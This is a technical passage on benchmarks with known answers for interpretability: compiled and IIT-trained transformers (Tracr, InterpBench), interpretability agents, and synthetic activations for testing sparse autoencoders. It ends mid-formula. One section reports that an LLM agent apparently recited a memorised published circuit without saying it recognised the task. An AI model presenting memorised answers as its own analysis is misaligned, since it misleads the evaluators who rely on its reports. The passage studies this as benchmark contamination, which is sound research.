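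Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2021), in *Thinking Like Transformers*, designed a small programming language, RASP, around the parts of a transformer. Every variable in RASP is a sequence with one value per position. A program starts with two variables, the tokens and their position numbers (called indices), and builds new ones with a few operations. An element-wise operation applies a function at each position separately, as a feed-forward layer does. A select operation compares every position with every other by a fixed rule and returns a table of yes/no values, which corresponds to an attention head's pattern of attention. An aggregate operation then averages a variable over the selected positions, which corresponds to the head's output.

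The standard example, frac_prevs, computes for each position what fraction of the tokens so far are the letter x:

```
is_x = (tokens == "x")
prevs = select(indices, indices, <=)
frac_prevs = aggregate(prevs, is_x)
```

The first line marks each x with 1 and everything else with 0. For each position, the second line selects that position and all earlier ones. The third averages the marks over the selected positions.

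Weiss and colleagues could tell from a program how many layers and heads a transformer needs to run it, but they did not work out the weights, which they considered outside the paper's scope. They trained transformers of those sizes on eight tasks. Most of the networks got more than 99.5% of test cases right, but in most tasks their attention patterns did not match the program's. The program for sorting, for example, needs two layers, yet networks with one layer did about as well. Those networks had apparently learned to count how often each token occurs and rebuild the order from the counts, which works when the alphabet is small. Training a network on a program's inputs and outputs therefore does not ensure that it runs the program. On three of the harder tasks, the team added a penalty for attention patterns that differed from the program's. The networks then learned similar patterns and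 still scored above 99%.

### How Tracr writes the weights

Lindner and colleagues built Tracr, a compiler that turns a program into the weights of a transformer. Tracr represents the program as a graph of variables and lists every value each variable could take, which is possible because the vocabulary and input length are limited. It then converts each variable into a piece of a transformer, assigns the pieces to layers so that each one comes after the pieces it depends on, and combines them into weight matrices.

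Each variable gets its own directions in the residual stream, at right angles to those of every other variable. A categorical variable, such as the token, gets one direction per category. A numerical variable gets a single direction, and its value is the distance along that direction. The compiled frac_prevs network has 14 dimensions, of which 12 hold the input: the tokens, the positions, a marker for the beginning of the text and a constant 1. The other two hold is_x and frac_prevs.

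Here is what each component does with the tokens x, a, x, b:

| Component | Part of the program | x | a | x | b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First attention layer | none, changes nothing | – | – | – | – |
| First feed-forward layer | is_x | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Second attention layer, where it looks | prevs | 1st | 1st–2nd | 1st–3rd | 1st–4th |
| Second attention layer, what it writes | frac_prevs | 1 | 1/2 | 2/3 | 1/2 |
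| Second feed-forward layer | none, changes nothing | – | – | – | – |

The two idle layers exist because the architecture always starts with an attention layer and pairs each attention layer with a feed-forward layer.

The attention head computes the fraction 2/3 at the third token as a weighted average. It gives every position a score, takes the exponential of each, and divides by the total to get weights that add up to 1. By default, Tracr gives a score of 100 to each selected position, 0 to each unselected one, and 50 to the beginning marker. At the third token, the first three positions score 100, so each gets a weight of almost exactly 1/3, and everything else gets a weight below e⁻⁵⁰. The head then averages is_x over those three positions, (1 + 0 + 1)/3 = 2/3, and adds the result along the frac_prevs direction. The beginning marker matters only when a position selects nothing, because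 its score is then the highest.

Tracr could compile programs for all the tasks in the RASP paper, including sorting and checking parentheses, although the team had to rewrite a few of the programs. For example, RASP lets a programmer combine two selections with "or", which a single attention head generally can't do.

The circuit for frac_prevs is known to be exactly the first feed-forward layer and the head in the second attention layer, so any other result from a circuit-finding method is wrong.

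### What makes compiled networks unnatural

Unlike a trained network, a compiled network has mostly zero weights and activations. Each variable has its own directions in every layer, even in layers that don't use it, so there is no superposition. The directions also line up with individual entries of the activation list. A method that assumes one neuron per feature would therefore do very well on a compiled network, but that advantage disappears in networks where features overlap. Lindner and colleagues point out that rotating the activations would hide the alignment between directions and entries. RASP's selections are also all or nothing, and its programs return one definite output, whereas language models assign probabilities to many possible next words. Lindner and colleagues therefore treat a good score on compiled networks as a minimum requirement for a method. They add that some methods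 might rely on properties that real networks have and compiled ones lack, so even a bad score is not quite conclusive.

They tried to make the networks more realistic by squeezing them. They inserted one matrix, W, between the residual stream and all the layers, so that each layer read from and wrote to a space with fewer dimensions. They froze the compiled weights and trained only W, to minimise

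loss = error in the final output + Σ over layers i of |hᵢ(x) − ĥᵢ(x)|²,

where hᵢ(x) is the output of layer i in the original network and ĥᵢ(x) is the same in the compressed one.

The frac_prevs network needed only 6 of its 14 dimensions to do the task about as accurately as before compression. With 8 dimensions, the variables that matter (the token x, is_x and frac_prevs) mostly had their own dimensions, while the network dropped the tokens a, b and c and stored the position numbers in overlapping directions. Is_x and the token x also partly overlapped, which makes sense because they hold nearly the same information. Principal component analysis, a standard way to reduce dimensions, did not separate the useful variables from the useless ones in this way. Interpreting these results required knowing the program.

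Compression worked less well for the sorting program. The compressed network sorted almost perfectly, but its layer outputs had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.8 with the originals, where 1 would mean that they pointed the same way. Lindner and colleagues traced the difference to the variable for each token's target position. The compiled network uses a separate direction for each possible position, and the compressed one seems to have replaced them with a single number, so the compiler's labels no longer describe exactly how it sorts. This happened even though training could change only one matrix and included a penalty on layer outputs meant to prevent it. Even a small amount of training can therefore make a known answer inaccurate, and a network made more realistic this way has to be checked again to confirm that it still runs the program.

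Producing many compiled networks is also difficult, because someone has to write the programs. Thurnherr and Scheurer (2024), in *TracrBench*, used language models to write them and assembled 121 compiled transformers. The language models did much worse as the programs got harder. Thurnherr and Scheurer recommend the collection for testing methods but not for developing them, because it is small and because compiled weights differ greatly from trained ones in sparsity and matrix rank. A method tuned on the collection would be fitted to properties specific to compiled weights.

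### Training a network to follow a program

The other way to build in an answer is to train an ordinary network to match the program internally. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*, introduced a method for this called interchange intervention training (IIT). The researcher first assigns each variable of the program to a part of the network. Training then performs the same interchange intervention on the program and the network, and penalises the network when their outputs differ.

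Write IntInv(M, b, s, V) for the output of model M on a base input b when V has the value it would have had on a source input s. If Mᴴ is the program, Mᴸ the network, Vᴴ a variable of the program and Π(Vᴴ) the part of the network assigned to it, the loss is

Σ over pairs (b, s) of Loss( IntInv(Mᴴ, b, s, Vᴴ), IntInv(Mᴸ, b, s, Π(Vᴴ)) ).

For frac_prevs, let the base input be x, a, x, b and the source be a, a, x, x. The program's is_x for the source is 0, 0, 1, 1. If we use those values when running the program on the base input, it returns 0, 0, 1/3, 1/2 instead of 1, 1/2, 2/3, 1/2. The network has to return the same new fractions when the component assigned to is_x takes its activation from the source. We would not expect this from a network that computed the fractions some other way.

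*Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks Applied to Glucose Prediction* (2025) used IIT outside benchmarks, on a network that predicts glucose for people with type 1 diabetes. The paper repeats the guarantee that makes IIT attractive to benchmark makers: if the loss reaches zero, the program is a causal abstraction of the network, meaning that interventions on the program correctly predict the results of the matching interventions on the network. The guarantee covers only the parts of the network assigned to a variable.

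*INTERPBENCH* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) showed that a network can meet every IIT requirement while components outside the intended circuit still affect its output. Its example is the program 3x + 2 and a network with three components, only one of which belongs to the circuit. Suppose the components compute 3x + 2, x and −x, and the network adds the results. On the input 1 they give 5, 1 and −1, which correctly sum to 5. If the first component takes its value from the input 4 instead, the sum is 14 + 1 − 1 = 14, which is the program's output for 4. But if only the second component takes its value from the input 4, the sum is 5 + 4 − 1 = 8, although that component is supposed to have no effect.

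A method that swapped one component at a time would correctly report that all three affect the output. The benchmark's answer key lists only one, so the benchmark would count the other two as errors.

Gupta and colleagues closed the leak with a second loss, and called the result strict interchange intervention training (SIIT). It swaps a component Vᴸ that no variable of the program maps to, and requires the output to stay correct for the base input:

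Σ over pairs (b, s) of Loss( y_b, IntInv(Mᴸ, b, s, Vᴸ) ),

where y_b is the correct output for b. In the example, the second component's swap gives 8 where y_b is 5, so training pushes that component towards having no effect. A third loss keeps the network accurate when nobody intervenes.

The strict loss allows a component outside the circuit to add a constant, since swapping a constant for itself changes nothing. The first version also swapped only one outside component at a time. Two components that backed each other up could have passed, because each would hide the effect of swapping the other. To discourage such backups in most of the later models, the team swapped each outside component with probability one half, all in the same run.

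### InterpBench and the check on its answers

The benchmark has 86 small transformers trained this way, 85 of them to run compiled programs. GPT-4 wrote 26 of the programs, and the other 59 came from TracrBench. Each layer of a compiled network maps to the same layer of the trained one, and each attention head maps to a randomly chosen head in that layer, so some heads have no role. The remaining model runs a simplified version of a circuit for indirect object identification (IOI), the task of completing "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Researchers had found the original circuit by hand in GPT-2 small, an early language model. Gupta and colleagues found that the weights of the strictly trained models are distributed much more like those of an ordinary network than the weights the compiler produces.

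InterpBench evaluates 16 of its program models and the IOI model in detail. Each network was trained until, on validation data, it agreed with its program after every swap and swapping any component outside the circuit left its output unchanged. Components were then swapped one by one on test data to measure how often the output became wrong. In 11 of the 16 program models, swapping any component in the circuit always made the output wrong. Swapping a component outside the circuit rarely did, and the highest rate was 9%, in the frac_prevs model. In models trained without the strict loss, which penalizes effects from outside the circuit, some outside components had large effects. The answer key is still imperfect, because one component of the intended circuit had no measurable effect in the model that copies its input unchanged.

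Replacing a component's activation with its average over the data led to the same conclusion, but replacing it with zero did not. In eight of the 16 program models, zeroing some component outside the circuit changed the output. In a model that compares the share of opening and closing brackets so far, zeroing the typical component outside the circuit changed 75% of the outputs. In a model that detects spam words, zeroing the circuit's components never changed the output, while zeroing one component outside it did so 10% of the time.

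Gupta and colleagues accept that this may mean their circuits "are not entirely true", and note that researchers widely regard zeroing as unreliable. The constants that strict training allows would explain part of the result, and most of the outside components with large effects under zeroing did have small activations that barely varied. Such a component belongs in the circuit if the circuit is meant to list everything the network needs in order to work, in which case the answer key is incomplete. It does not belong if the circuit is meant to explain why the output differs between inputs.

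The usual faithfulness test is harder, since it replaces every component outside the circuit at once. When the replacements were averages, the 14 models that output categories kept between 63% and 100% of their accuracy. The frac_prevs model got 0% when an answer had to be within 0.05 of the right one, and 84% when it had to be within 0.25, a very lenient standard because the right answers lie between 0 and 1. These circuits are correct by design, yet several would look doubtful to a researcher who didn't know that. Gupta and colleagues attribute the low scores to the size of the intervention, which moves many activations away from their usual values together, and they expect the same problem in ordinary networks. Small errors may also have added up because training had replaced outside components only one at a time.

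### Which circuit-finding methods did best

Gupta and colleagues knew the true circuit in each network, so they could compare methods for finding circuits. Each method produces a ranking of the network's edges, the connections that carry one component's output to a later component's input, by how likely they are to belong to the circuit. Each method's score is its edge AUROC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen edge in the true circuit above a randomly chosen edge outside it. A perfect method scores 1 and guessing scores ½.

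ACDC (automatic circuit discovery) works backwards through the network from the output, intervenes on each edge, and removes it if the output hardly changes. Subnetwork probing learns a mask that switches components on or off, with a penalty for each one it keeps. An edge-level version masks connections instead. Edge attribution patching (EAP) uses gradients to estimate the importance of all edges at once and drops those below a threshold. EAP with integrated gradients averages the gradient over several points.

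| Method compared with ACDC | p-value | Chance that ACDC scores higher |
|---|---|---|
| Subnetwork probing on components | 0.0004 | 0.74 |
| Subnetwork probing on edges | 0.028 | 0.54 |
| EAP | 0.00006 | 0.91 |
| EAP with integrated gradients | 0.099 | 0.56 |

The last column gives the probability that a score drawn at random from ACDC's results beats one drawn from the other method's, so ½ means no difference. ACDC clearly beat plain EAP and component-level probing, but did not differ significantly from EAP with integrated gradients at the usual threshold of 0.05. Edge-level probing was significantly worse than ACDC, though only by a small margin, and it did not differ significantly from EAP with integrated gradients. The paper names an unpaired test, but its p-values look like those of a paired test, which compares two methods model by model. The smallest reported value, 0.000031, is the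 lowest that a paired test on 16 models can give. A paired test can find a significant difference when one method is slightly ahead on most models. On a model that checks whether each token's length is odd or even, every method except plain EAP beat ACDC.

The result on component-level probing best shows the benchmark's value. An earlier comparison, which mostly used circuits worked out by hand, had found ACDC and subnetwork probing about equally good. Those circuits are unreliable standards for judging a method. When Gupta and colleagues swapped components in GPT-2 small on the IOI task, some components outside the published circuit had larger effects than some inside it. Swapping the first feed-forward layer changed the output 99.9% of the time, but the published circuit does not include that layer because the original researchers did not study it.

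There are two reasons to be careful with the new ranking. Component-level probing returns components rather than edges, so the scoring counted an edge as found if the method found both of its ends. In frac_prevs, the scoring would therefore add an edge from the first feed-forward layer straight to the output, which the program doesn't use, even to a perfect list of components. Some of ACDC's large lead over component-level probing probably comes from this conversion, since the lead nearly disappears when probing works on edges. Gupta and colleagues also found unusually small gradients in their models, which may have worsened the results of gradient-based methods.

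The known answer applies only to whole attention heads. Separate parts of a head determine where it attends and what it copies, and strict training doesn't control how the computation is divided between them, so the benchmark merges them before scoring. A method meant to distinguish those parts can't be checked on these models.

### Agents that explain circuits, and circuits they may remember

Finding a circuit doesn't explain what its components do. Researchers now use agents, which are language models that write and run their own experiments, to work that out. A natural test of an agent is whether it reproduces a published analysis. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) tested an agent based on Claude Opus 4.1 this way on six published circuits, and its explanations were competitive with the experts'.

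Then they asked Opus 4.1 what it knew about the IOI circuit, without giving it any experiments to run. It listed the attention heads by layer and number, with the role of each. Nothing in the agent's analyses had revealed this knowledge. It never mentioned recognising the task, it mostly avoided the paper's terms, and its explanations still contained mistakes. On a task about tracking which object is in which box, the model guessed an algorithm that closely resembled the published circuit, though it did not claim to know that circuit.

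To find out how far the agent relied on memory, Haklay and colleagues replaced each experimental result with a mixture of (1 − α) times the real result and α times a shuffled version. An agent that only recited the published answer would do equally well at every α. The agent's accuracy on the IOI task hardly changed at lower levels of noise but fell sharply once α passed 0.7, so it was using the experiments. Its stable accuracy at lower noise is harder to interpret, since it may have been relying on memory or may have detected the pattern despite the noise.

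The published answers can also be wrong. One attention head that researchers had labelled a "previous-token head" attended most to the previous token in only 42% of 150 ordinary texts.

Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) introduced AgenticInterpBench in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* It uses 84 of InterpBench's circuits, leaving out the IOI ones because agents may have memorised them. The team traced each of the 163 components back to the line of RASP it runs, then labelled it with one of five roles and a short description. For example, an aggregator combines information from several positions, and an indicator marks whether some condition holds. The agent receives the circuit and some example inputs and outputs, and has to give each component's role and description and say what the whole network does.

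The HyVE agent observes a component, proposes a hypothesis about it, and tests the hypothesis by intervening on the network, with up to three attempts per component. Two language models graded each description, and the lower grade counted. On a sample, these grades agreed well with those of human judges.

| Model running HyVE | Correct role | Description score (0 to 1) | Correct task | Code that ran without error |
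|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79% | 0.58 | 75% | 93% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 0.59 | 83% | 80% |
| GPT-5.4 | 74% | 0.46 | 63% | 52% |
| Qwen3 Coder 30B | 67% | 0.25 | 25% | 62% |

The role scores are less impressive than they look, because a component's type alone seems to narrow its role to two or three options. The benchmark has 43 attention components and 120 feed-forward ones. Likewise, 43 components are aggregators or routers, and 120 have one of the other three roles. If so, an agent that called every attention component an aggregator and every feed-forward one a mapper, the most common role for each, would be right 104 times out of 163, or 64%. Qwen3 Coder's 67% is barely better than that, which fits its poor descriptions. The description score is the more demanding measure, and no model scored above 0.59 on it.

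The task scores have a similar weakness, because the agent can often work out the task from the examples without looking inside the network. Khan and colleagues gave Claude Code, a general-purpose coding agent, the same information as HyVE on 31 of the tasks. It matched HyVE's task accuracy of 77%, but it intervened on the network in only 15 cases, and in four it never loaded the network. Removing HyVE's testing stage lowered its task accuracy by 1 to 14 percentage points, depending on the model. Testing therefore helps, but the agents would have got many of these answers without it.

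The benchmark removes the simplest kind of memorisation because its networks are new, so no paper describes what each of their components does. It is less effective against informed guessing, which Haklay and colleagues also warned about, because short programs that count or compare tokens have only a few plausible parts. Later language models may also train on the answers, since frac_prevs was published in 2021 and anyone can download InterpBench's models and their circuits.

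Khan and colleagues also tried HyVE on an ordinary language model, Llama-3-8B, using a circuit of ten components that adds three numbers. The reference answers came from the team's own interventions, and three people graded the descriptions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 described eight components correctly and two partly. GPT-5.4 got six right and three partly right. Gemini 3.1 Pro, whose descriptions had scored highest on the constructed circuits, got one right, two partly right and seven wrong. It often mistook a signal that correlated with the answer for a cause. Ten components in one circuit are too few to rank the models, but Gemini's drop from first to last suggests that a high score on small programs is weak evidence that an agent will explain a larger trained network well.

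## Artificial activations made from known features

InterpBench specifies which components of a network do what, but not the feature directions in the network's activations. Compiled networks have known feature directions, but these never overlap, and sparse autoencoders are designed to handle overlap. Researchers testing sparse autoencoders therefore often leave out the network. They make up a set of feature directions, add a few of them together at a time to create artificial activations, and check whether the autoencoder finds the original directions.

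### From toy networks to made-up activations

The idea grew out of *Toy Models of Superposition*, which studied small networks that squeeze a long list of features into a short list of numbers and then rebuild the original. The input x is a list of n features, most of which are zero in any one example. The network multiplies x by a matrix W to get an activation h with fewer than n entries, and rebuilds the input from it:

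h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero, b is a list of constants, and training reduces the squared difference between x and x′. The features are the inputs, and column i of W is the direction the network learns for feature i.

Whether the triangle from the first section, which fits three features into two dimensions, is worth using depends on how often the features occur together. Suppose each feature is on with probability p, always at strength 1. The network could instead give two features a dimension each and always guess p for the third, which costs a squared error of p(1 − p) on average. The triangle makes no error when one feature is on, and when two are on, their readings of ½ add up to an error of ½. When all three are on, their directions cancel and every reading is 0, for an error of 3. The average is

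3p²(1 − p) × ½ + p³ × 3 = 1.5p²(1 + p).

At p = 0.1 the triangle gives an error of 0.0165, while dropping a feature gives an error of 0.09. The errors are equal at p = ⅓, and above that the triangle is worse. A trained network can also adjust the lengths of its directions and its constants, so its switching point will differ. The trained networks followed the same pattern, keeping only the most important features when the inputs were dense and representing more as the inputs became sparser.

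In the same year, Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge took the network out of the experiment, in Conjecture's *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders* (2022), an interim report from an AI company. They drew feature directions at random, twice as many as there were dimensions, and generated activations with the formula

a = c₁d₁ + c₂d₂ + … + c_N·d_N,

where dᵢ is the direction of feature i, with length 1, and cᵢ is its strength, which is zero for all but a few features at a time. They made some features more frequent than others and some more likely to occur together. Then they trained a sparse autoencoder on the activations without showing it the directions.

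The autoencoder found the right directions, and it nearly did so even when its dictionary was up to eight times larger than the true list. The researchers had thought it plausible that it would instead reconstruct the activations well using the wrong directions. It succeeded only when the strength of the penalty that keeps activations sparse fell within a range spanning almost a factor of ten. With a weaker penalty, it reconstructed the activations well but missed the true directions.

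Nobody can check for that failure on a real network, so the team looked for signs of success that don't require knowing the true features. One was agreement between dictionaries of different sizes, since dictionaries that find the true features should match, while those that fail can differ in many ways. On the artificial data, agreement peaked at the correct size and penalty. On activations from a small language model, it was much lower and the plots looked different, and the team could not tell whether they had found the model's features. One of the researchers later suspected that the language-model autoencoders had not trained for long enough. He also doubted that sparse autoencoders learn the features that matter most to a network's computation, because they pick out directions that are easy to separate.

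### What an autoencoder computes, and how to score it

For an activation a, a sparse autoencoder computes a list f of strengths, one per dictionary entry, and a reconstruction â:

f = σ(W_enc(a − b_dec) + b_enc)

â = W_dec·f + b_dec

The matrix W_enc is the encoder, the columns of W_dec are the dictionary entries, and the two b terms are learned constants. The function σ sets most of the strengths in f to zero. In the original design, training minimises the squared error |a − â|² plus a penalty of λ times the sum of the strengths.

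That penalty also makes the strengths too small. A commenter on Conjecture's report gave the example of an autoencoder with one entry that has to represent the number 2. If λ is 1, the loss for an output of x is (x − 2)² + x, which is smallest at x = 1.5.

Most later designs limit the number of active entries instead. TopK keeps the k largest strengths for each activation. BatchTopK keeps the largest across a whole batch, so some activations get more than k and others fewer. JumpReLU learns a threshold for each entry and sets strengths below it to zero. Matryoshka autoencoders divide the dictionary into nested groups, such as the first 128 entries and the first 512, and train each group to reconstruct the activation on its own.

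Researchers can measure explained variance for any of these without knowing the true features. Explained variance is 1 minus the average squared error divided by the variance of the activations. Three other scores require the true features, and two of those use cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors in the same direction and 0 for vectors at right angles.

| Score | How it works |
|---|---|
| Nearest-direction cosine | For each true feature, take the highest cosine similarity with any dictionary entry. Researchers report the average, or the share of features above some threshold. |
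| Matched mean cosine | Pair each dictionary entry with a different true feature so that the total similarity is as high as possible, and average over the pairs. |
| F1 | Treat each entry as a detector for the true feature closest to it in direction. Precision P is the share of its firings that are correct, recall R is the share of the feature's occurrences it catches, and F1 = 2PR/(P + R). |

Two features can share the same dictionary entry under the nearest-direction score but not under the matched score. Neither score depends on when an entry fires, which is the only thing F1 measures.

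### Perfect reconstruction with the wrong dictionary

Suppose a network represents "dog" by the direction (1, 0) and "golden retriever" by (0, 1), and each feature has strength 1 whenever it is on. Every golden retriever is a dog, so the child feature never occurs without its parent. The only possible nonzero activations are then (1, 1) for golden retrievers and (1, 0) for other dogs.

A dictionary with entries (1, 0) and (1, 1)/√2 reconstructs both activations exactly, using its first entry at strength 1 for the first and its second entry at strength √2 for the second. Its explained variance is 1, and it never needs more than one entry at a time. The true dictionary also reconstructs both exactly, but it needs two entries for a golden retriever, with strengths that sum to 2 instead of √2. The wrong dictionary therefore scores better under a training objective that rewards sparsity.

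The second entry is the nearest to the child's direction, with a cosine similarity of 1/√2 ≈ 0.71. The parent's nearest cosine is 1, so the average nearest cosine is 0.85, and the matched mean cosine is also 0.85. If a feature counts as found when its nearest cosine exceeds 0.8, the dictionary has found one of the two features.

Suppose half of the dogs are golden retrievers. The first entry never fires for them, so as a detector of dogs it has a precision of 1, a recall of ½ and an F1 of ⅔. A researcher who labelled it "dog" from the examples that activate it would be wrong about half of all dogs. This is an example of feature absorption. The second entry has an F1 of 1 as a detector of golden retrievers, but its direction is wrong because it is equally close to both true features. The error matters when someone intervenes on the network. Subtracting this entry from (1, 1) leaves (0, 0)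 instead of (1, 0), which removes the dog feature along with the breed feature.

The same example shows why Matryoshka training can help. Suppose the first group contains only one entry, which must reconstruct both activations, and let r be the share of dogs that are golden retrievers. Choosing (1, 0) gives an average squared error of r, because it misses the child feature. Choosing (1, 1)/√2 gives ½(1 − r), because the squared error is ½ for each dog that isn't a golden retriever. So (1, 0) is the better of these two choices when r is below ⅓. The first entry then has to fire for every dog, including golden retrievers, and the second entry only has to supply (0, 1). When r is above ⅓, the first entry mixes the two features.

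### 3,200 features in 100 dimensions

The dictionary in this example was chosen to fail, but trained autoencoders also fail in this way. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) generated activations with 100 dimensions from 3,200 random feature directions, or 32 per dimension. Earlier artificial tests typically had about twice as many features as dimensions, while autoencoders for language models often have dictionaries at least 32 times larger than the activation. The autoencoders in this test had advantages that a user of a real network lacks. Each had 3,200 entries, the true number of features, and was set to use 20 at a time, the true average. The features were also independent of each other.

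In one version, every feature occurred equally often, in 0.625% of activations. A feature counted as found if some entry had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it. The BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka autoencoders explained about 67% of the variance but found almost none of the features. BatchTopK found 3 out of 3,200, while TopK found 99.9%.

In the other version, feature frequencies had a long tail, as those of real features seem to, and ranged from about 3 in a million to about 6%. All four designs explained about 0.71 of the variance, but TopK found 43% of the features and the other three found between 7% and 9%. Almost all of the features they found were among the most frequent.

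The second result looks worse when judged by the number of features found than by how often those features occur. With these frequencies, the most common 8% of features account for about 55% of all occurrences, and the most common 43% account for nearly 99%. An autoencoder that finds only these common features still captures much of what the activations contain. But it would be little help to someone looking for a rare feature, such as one that signals an unusual kind of error.

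The explained variance is less impressive than it looks. Among 3,200 random directions in a space of 100 dimensions, the one closest to a given activation typically has a cosine similarity of about 0.35 with it, so using that direction removes about 0.35² ≈ 12% of the activation's squared length. Repeating this on the remainder, for 20 steps in all, leaves about 0.88²⁰ ≈ 8%. A dictionary of random directions could therefore explain roughly nine-tenths of the variance with 20 entries, if the encoder chose them one at a time. Ordinary encoders choose them all at once and do worse, but an explained variance of 0.7 is clearly possible without a single correct direction.

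TopK's success shows that the activations contained enough information to find the features. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that TopK's strict limit on every activation may leave less room for alternative solutions. This is plausible, since BatchTopK differs mainly in applying the limit to a batch as a whole.

Even when a dictionary contains the true directions, an encoder can also misjudge which features are active. With 20 features active at a strength of about 1, reading along the direction of an inactive feature typically gives an error of 0.48, because all the directions overlap a little. With 3,180 inactive features, many of those errors will be large. If an encoder read every true direction this way and kept the 20 highest readings, only about a third of them would belong to active features. The recovery score in this experiment can't detect such mistakes because it is computed only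 from the dictionary.

### SynthSAEBench

*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) is a larger and more realistic test that measures both the directions and the firings. It has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. The activations follow the same formula as before, plus a constant offset, but the rule for choosing which features are on is more elaborate.

For each activation, it draws a random number gᵢ for every feature from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Feature i fires if gᵢ exceeds a threshold chosen to give it the right frequency. A feature that fires 40% of the time has a threshold of 0.25, and one that fires 0.05% of the time has a threshold of 3.29. To make features correlated, the benchmark builds each gᵢ partly from 25 random numbers that all features share:

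gᵢ = Fᵢ₁ε₁ + … + Fᵢ,₂₅ε₂₅ + √δᵢ·ηᵢ

The ε are the shared numbers, ηᵢ belongs to feature i alone, and δᵢ keeps the variance at 1. Two features with similar weights F tend to fire together. In the standard settings, those weights are small, and the correlation between two features' numbers is typically about 0.05.

The hierarchy creates much stronger dependence. The benchmark arranges 10,880 of the features in 128 trees, each with three levels below the root and four children per parent. If a parent is off, all its children are set to zero. If several siblings would fire, the benchmark keeps one at random, since an animal can't be both a dog and a bird. A child's strength also rises and falls with its parent's. These rules would make children fire too rarely, so the benchmark raises their initial probability. For example, if a feature should fire 1% of the time and its parent fires 10% of the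 time, the benchmark first turns the feature on with 10% probability, then keeps it on only if the parent is on. A further correction accounts for children switched off because a sibling was kept instead.

The features overlap because they are crowded together. The benchmark draws the 16,384 directions at random and then pushes them apart for 100 steps, after which the average feature still has an absolute cosine similarity of about 0.15 with its nearest neighbour. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate that a billion features would overlap about this much in a language model with roughly 2,000 dimensions. On average, 34 features are active at once.

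The autoencoders had 4,096 entries and were each trained on 200 million activations, which takes 15 to 20 minutes on one GPU. The average number of active entries ranged from 15 to 45, with five runs at each setting. Matryoshka autoencoders had the best matched cosine and the best F1, at about 0.88, although they reconstructed the activations poorly. BatchTopK and JumpReLU had nearly identical results. All of the autoencoders detected more of the true occurrences when they could use more entries at once, but they also produced more false alarms.

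To see how much better a detector could do, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained probes, simple linear classifiers that learn from the correct labels. On the 4,096 most frequent features, the probes had an average F1 of 0.974. The activations have an average length of 28, and a random direction in 768 dimensions picks up about 1/√768 of that, so interference gives a typical error of about 1 when reading an inactive feature's direction. Active features have strengths of 4 to 5, well above this error, which explains the probes' high score. Probes have an unfair advantage because they receive the labels, but their score shows that a linear reading could extract the information, so noise can't explain most of the autoencoders' shortfall.

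Autoencoders also do badly on language models, but defenders of the method can argue that the models' features may not really be directions. That argument doesn't apply to SynthSAEBench, where the formula makes every feature a direction, and no design recovered them all. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that the autoencoders and how researchers train them are at fault. They call the benchmark a lower-bound test because a design that fails when its main assumption is true is unlikely to work on a real network.

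Chanin and Garriga-Alonso deliberately used a dictionary of 4,096 entries for 16,384 features, because they believe that dictionaries for language models are always smaller than the true number of features. One objection is that no design can represent all the features with so few entries. Squared error also rewards entries that mix several features when the dictionary is too small, but they regard avoiding this as part of the task. The experiment by Korznikov and colleagues supports them, because three of its four designs failed with a dictionary of exactly the right size.

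A harder problem is that the two teams disagree about which design is best. Korznikov and colleagues ran their four autoencoders on SynthSAEBench and measured recovery by nearest-direction cosine:

| Design | Recovery, about 20 active entries | Explained variance | Recovery, about 100 active entries | Explained variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.64 | 0.90 | 0.83 | 0.95 |
| JumpReLU | 0.44 | 0.84 | 0.50 | 0.89 |
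| BatchTopK | 0.32 | 0.80 | 0.49 | 0.89 |
| Matryoshka | 0.31 | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.84 |

Matryoshka ranks last here but ranked first for Chanin and Garriga-Alonso. They did not test TopK, used different recovery scores, and adjusted the training of some designs to suit artificial data. For Matryoshka, they also added a new loss term to revive entries that never fire. Both teams had the true features, so the disagreement does not come from lacking a known answer, which is a worry with real networks. With a known answer, we can check whether a particular trained autoencoder found the features, but a claim about a whole design also depends on how well each team trained it.

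### Changing one property at a time

As with XAI-Bench, the clearest findings come from changing one property at a time. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso did this to study Matching Pursuit autoencoders, which have no separate encoder. These autoencoders pick the dictionary entry that best fits the activation, subtract its contribution, and repeat the process on the remainder. In the standard test, they explained more variance than any other design but recovered the known features poorly.

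The team then varied the number of dimensions from 256 to 1,536, which changes how crowded the features are. As crowding increased, the other designs explained less of the variance, as expected. Matching Pursuit explained more, even though its matched cosine and F1 fell. The earlier calculation with random directions chose entries in the same way and shows how this can happen. When directions are crowded, some entry will always fit the remainder by chance, and an encoder that searches for the best fit will use it. On a real network, a researcher would see only the improved reconstruction and might well mistake it for progress.

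They repeated the comparison with stronger correlations, deeper hierarchies, different frequencies and more variable feature strengths. Matryoshka generally recovered the features best, and Matching Pursuit generally had the best reconstruction. Raising the correlations increased the explained variance of most designs and slightly lowered F1, which fits the idea that autoencoders use fewer entries by merging features that occur together. When they made feature strengths much more variable, the original design with its simple penalty had the best matched cosine, and they don't know why.

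Simon, Adams and Zou (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, used the same strategy to study feature death, in which many dictionary entries never fire on any input. Autoencoders with identical settings had almost no dead entries on GPT-2 but 72% on AlphaFold3, which predicts protein structures. The researchers suspected that the average activation caused the difference. For example, if one dimension is always around 1,000 while the others vary around zero, an entry whose encoder weight on that dimension is +0.01 gets a constant boost of about 10 and always fires, while one with a weight of −0.01 gets about −10 and never fires.

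They measured the problem by γ, the length of the average activation divided by the length of the list of standard deviations. At the start of training, the share of entries that can never rise above zero should then be

Φ(−C/γ),

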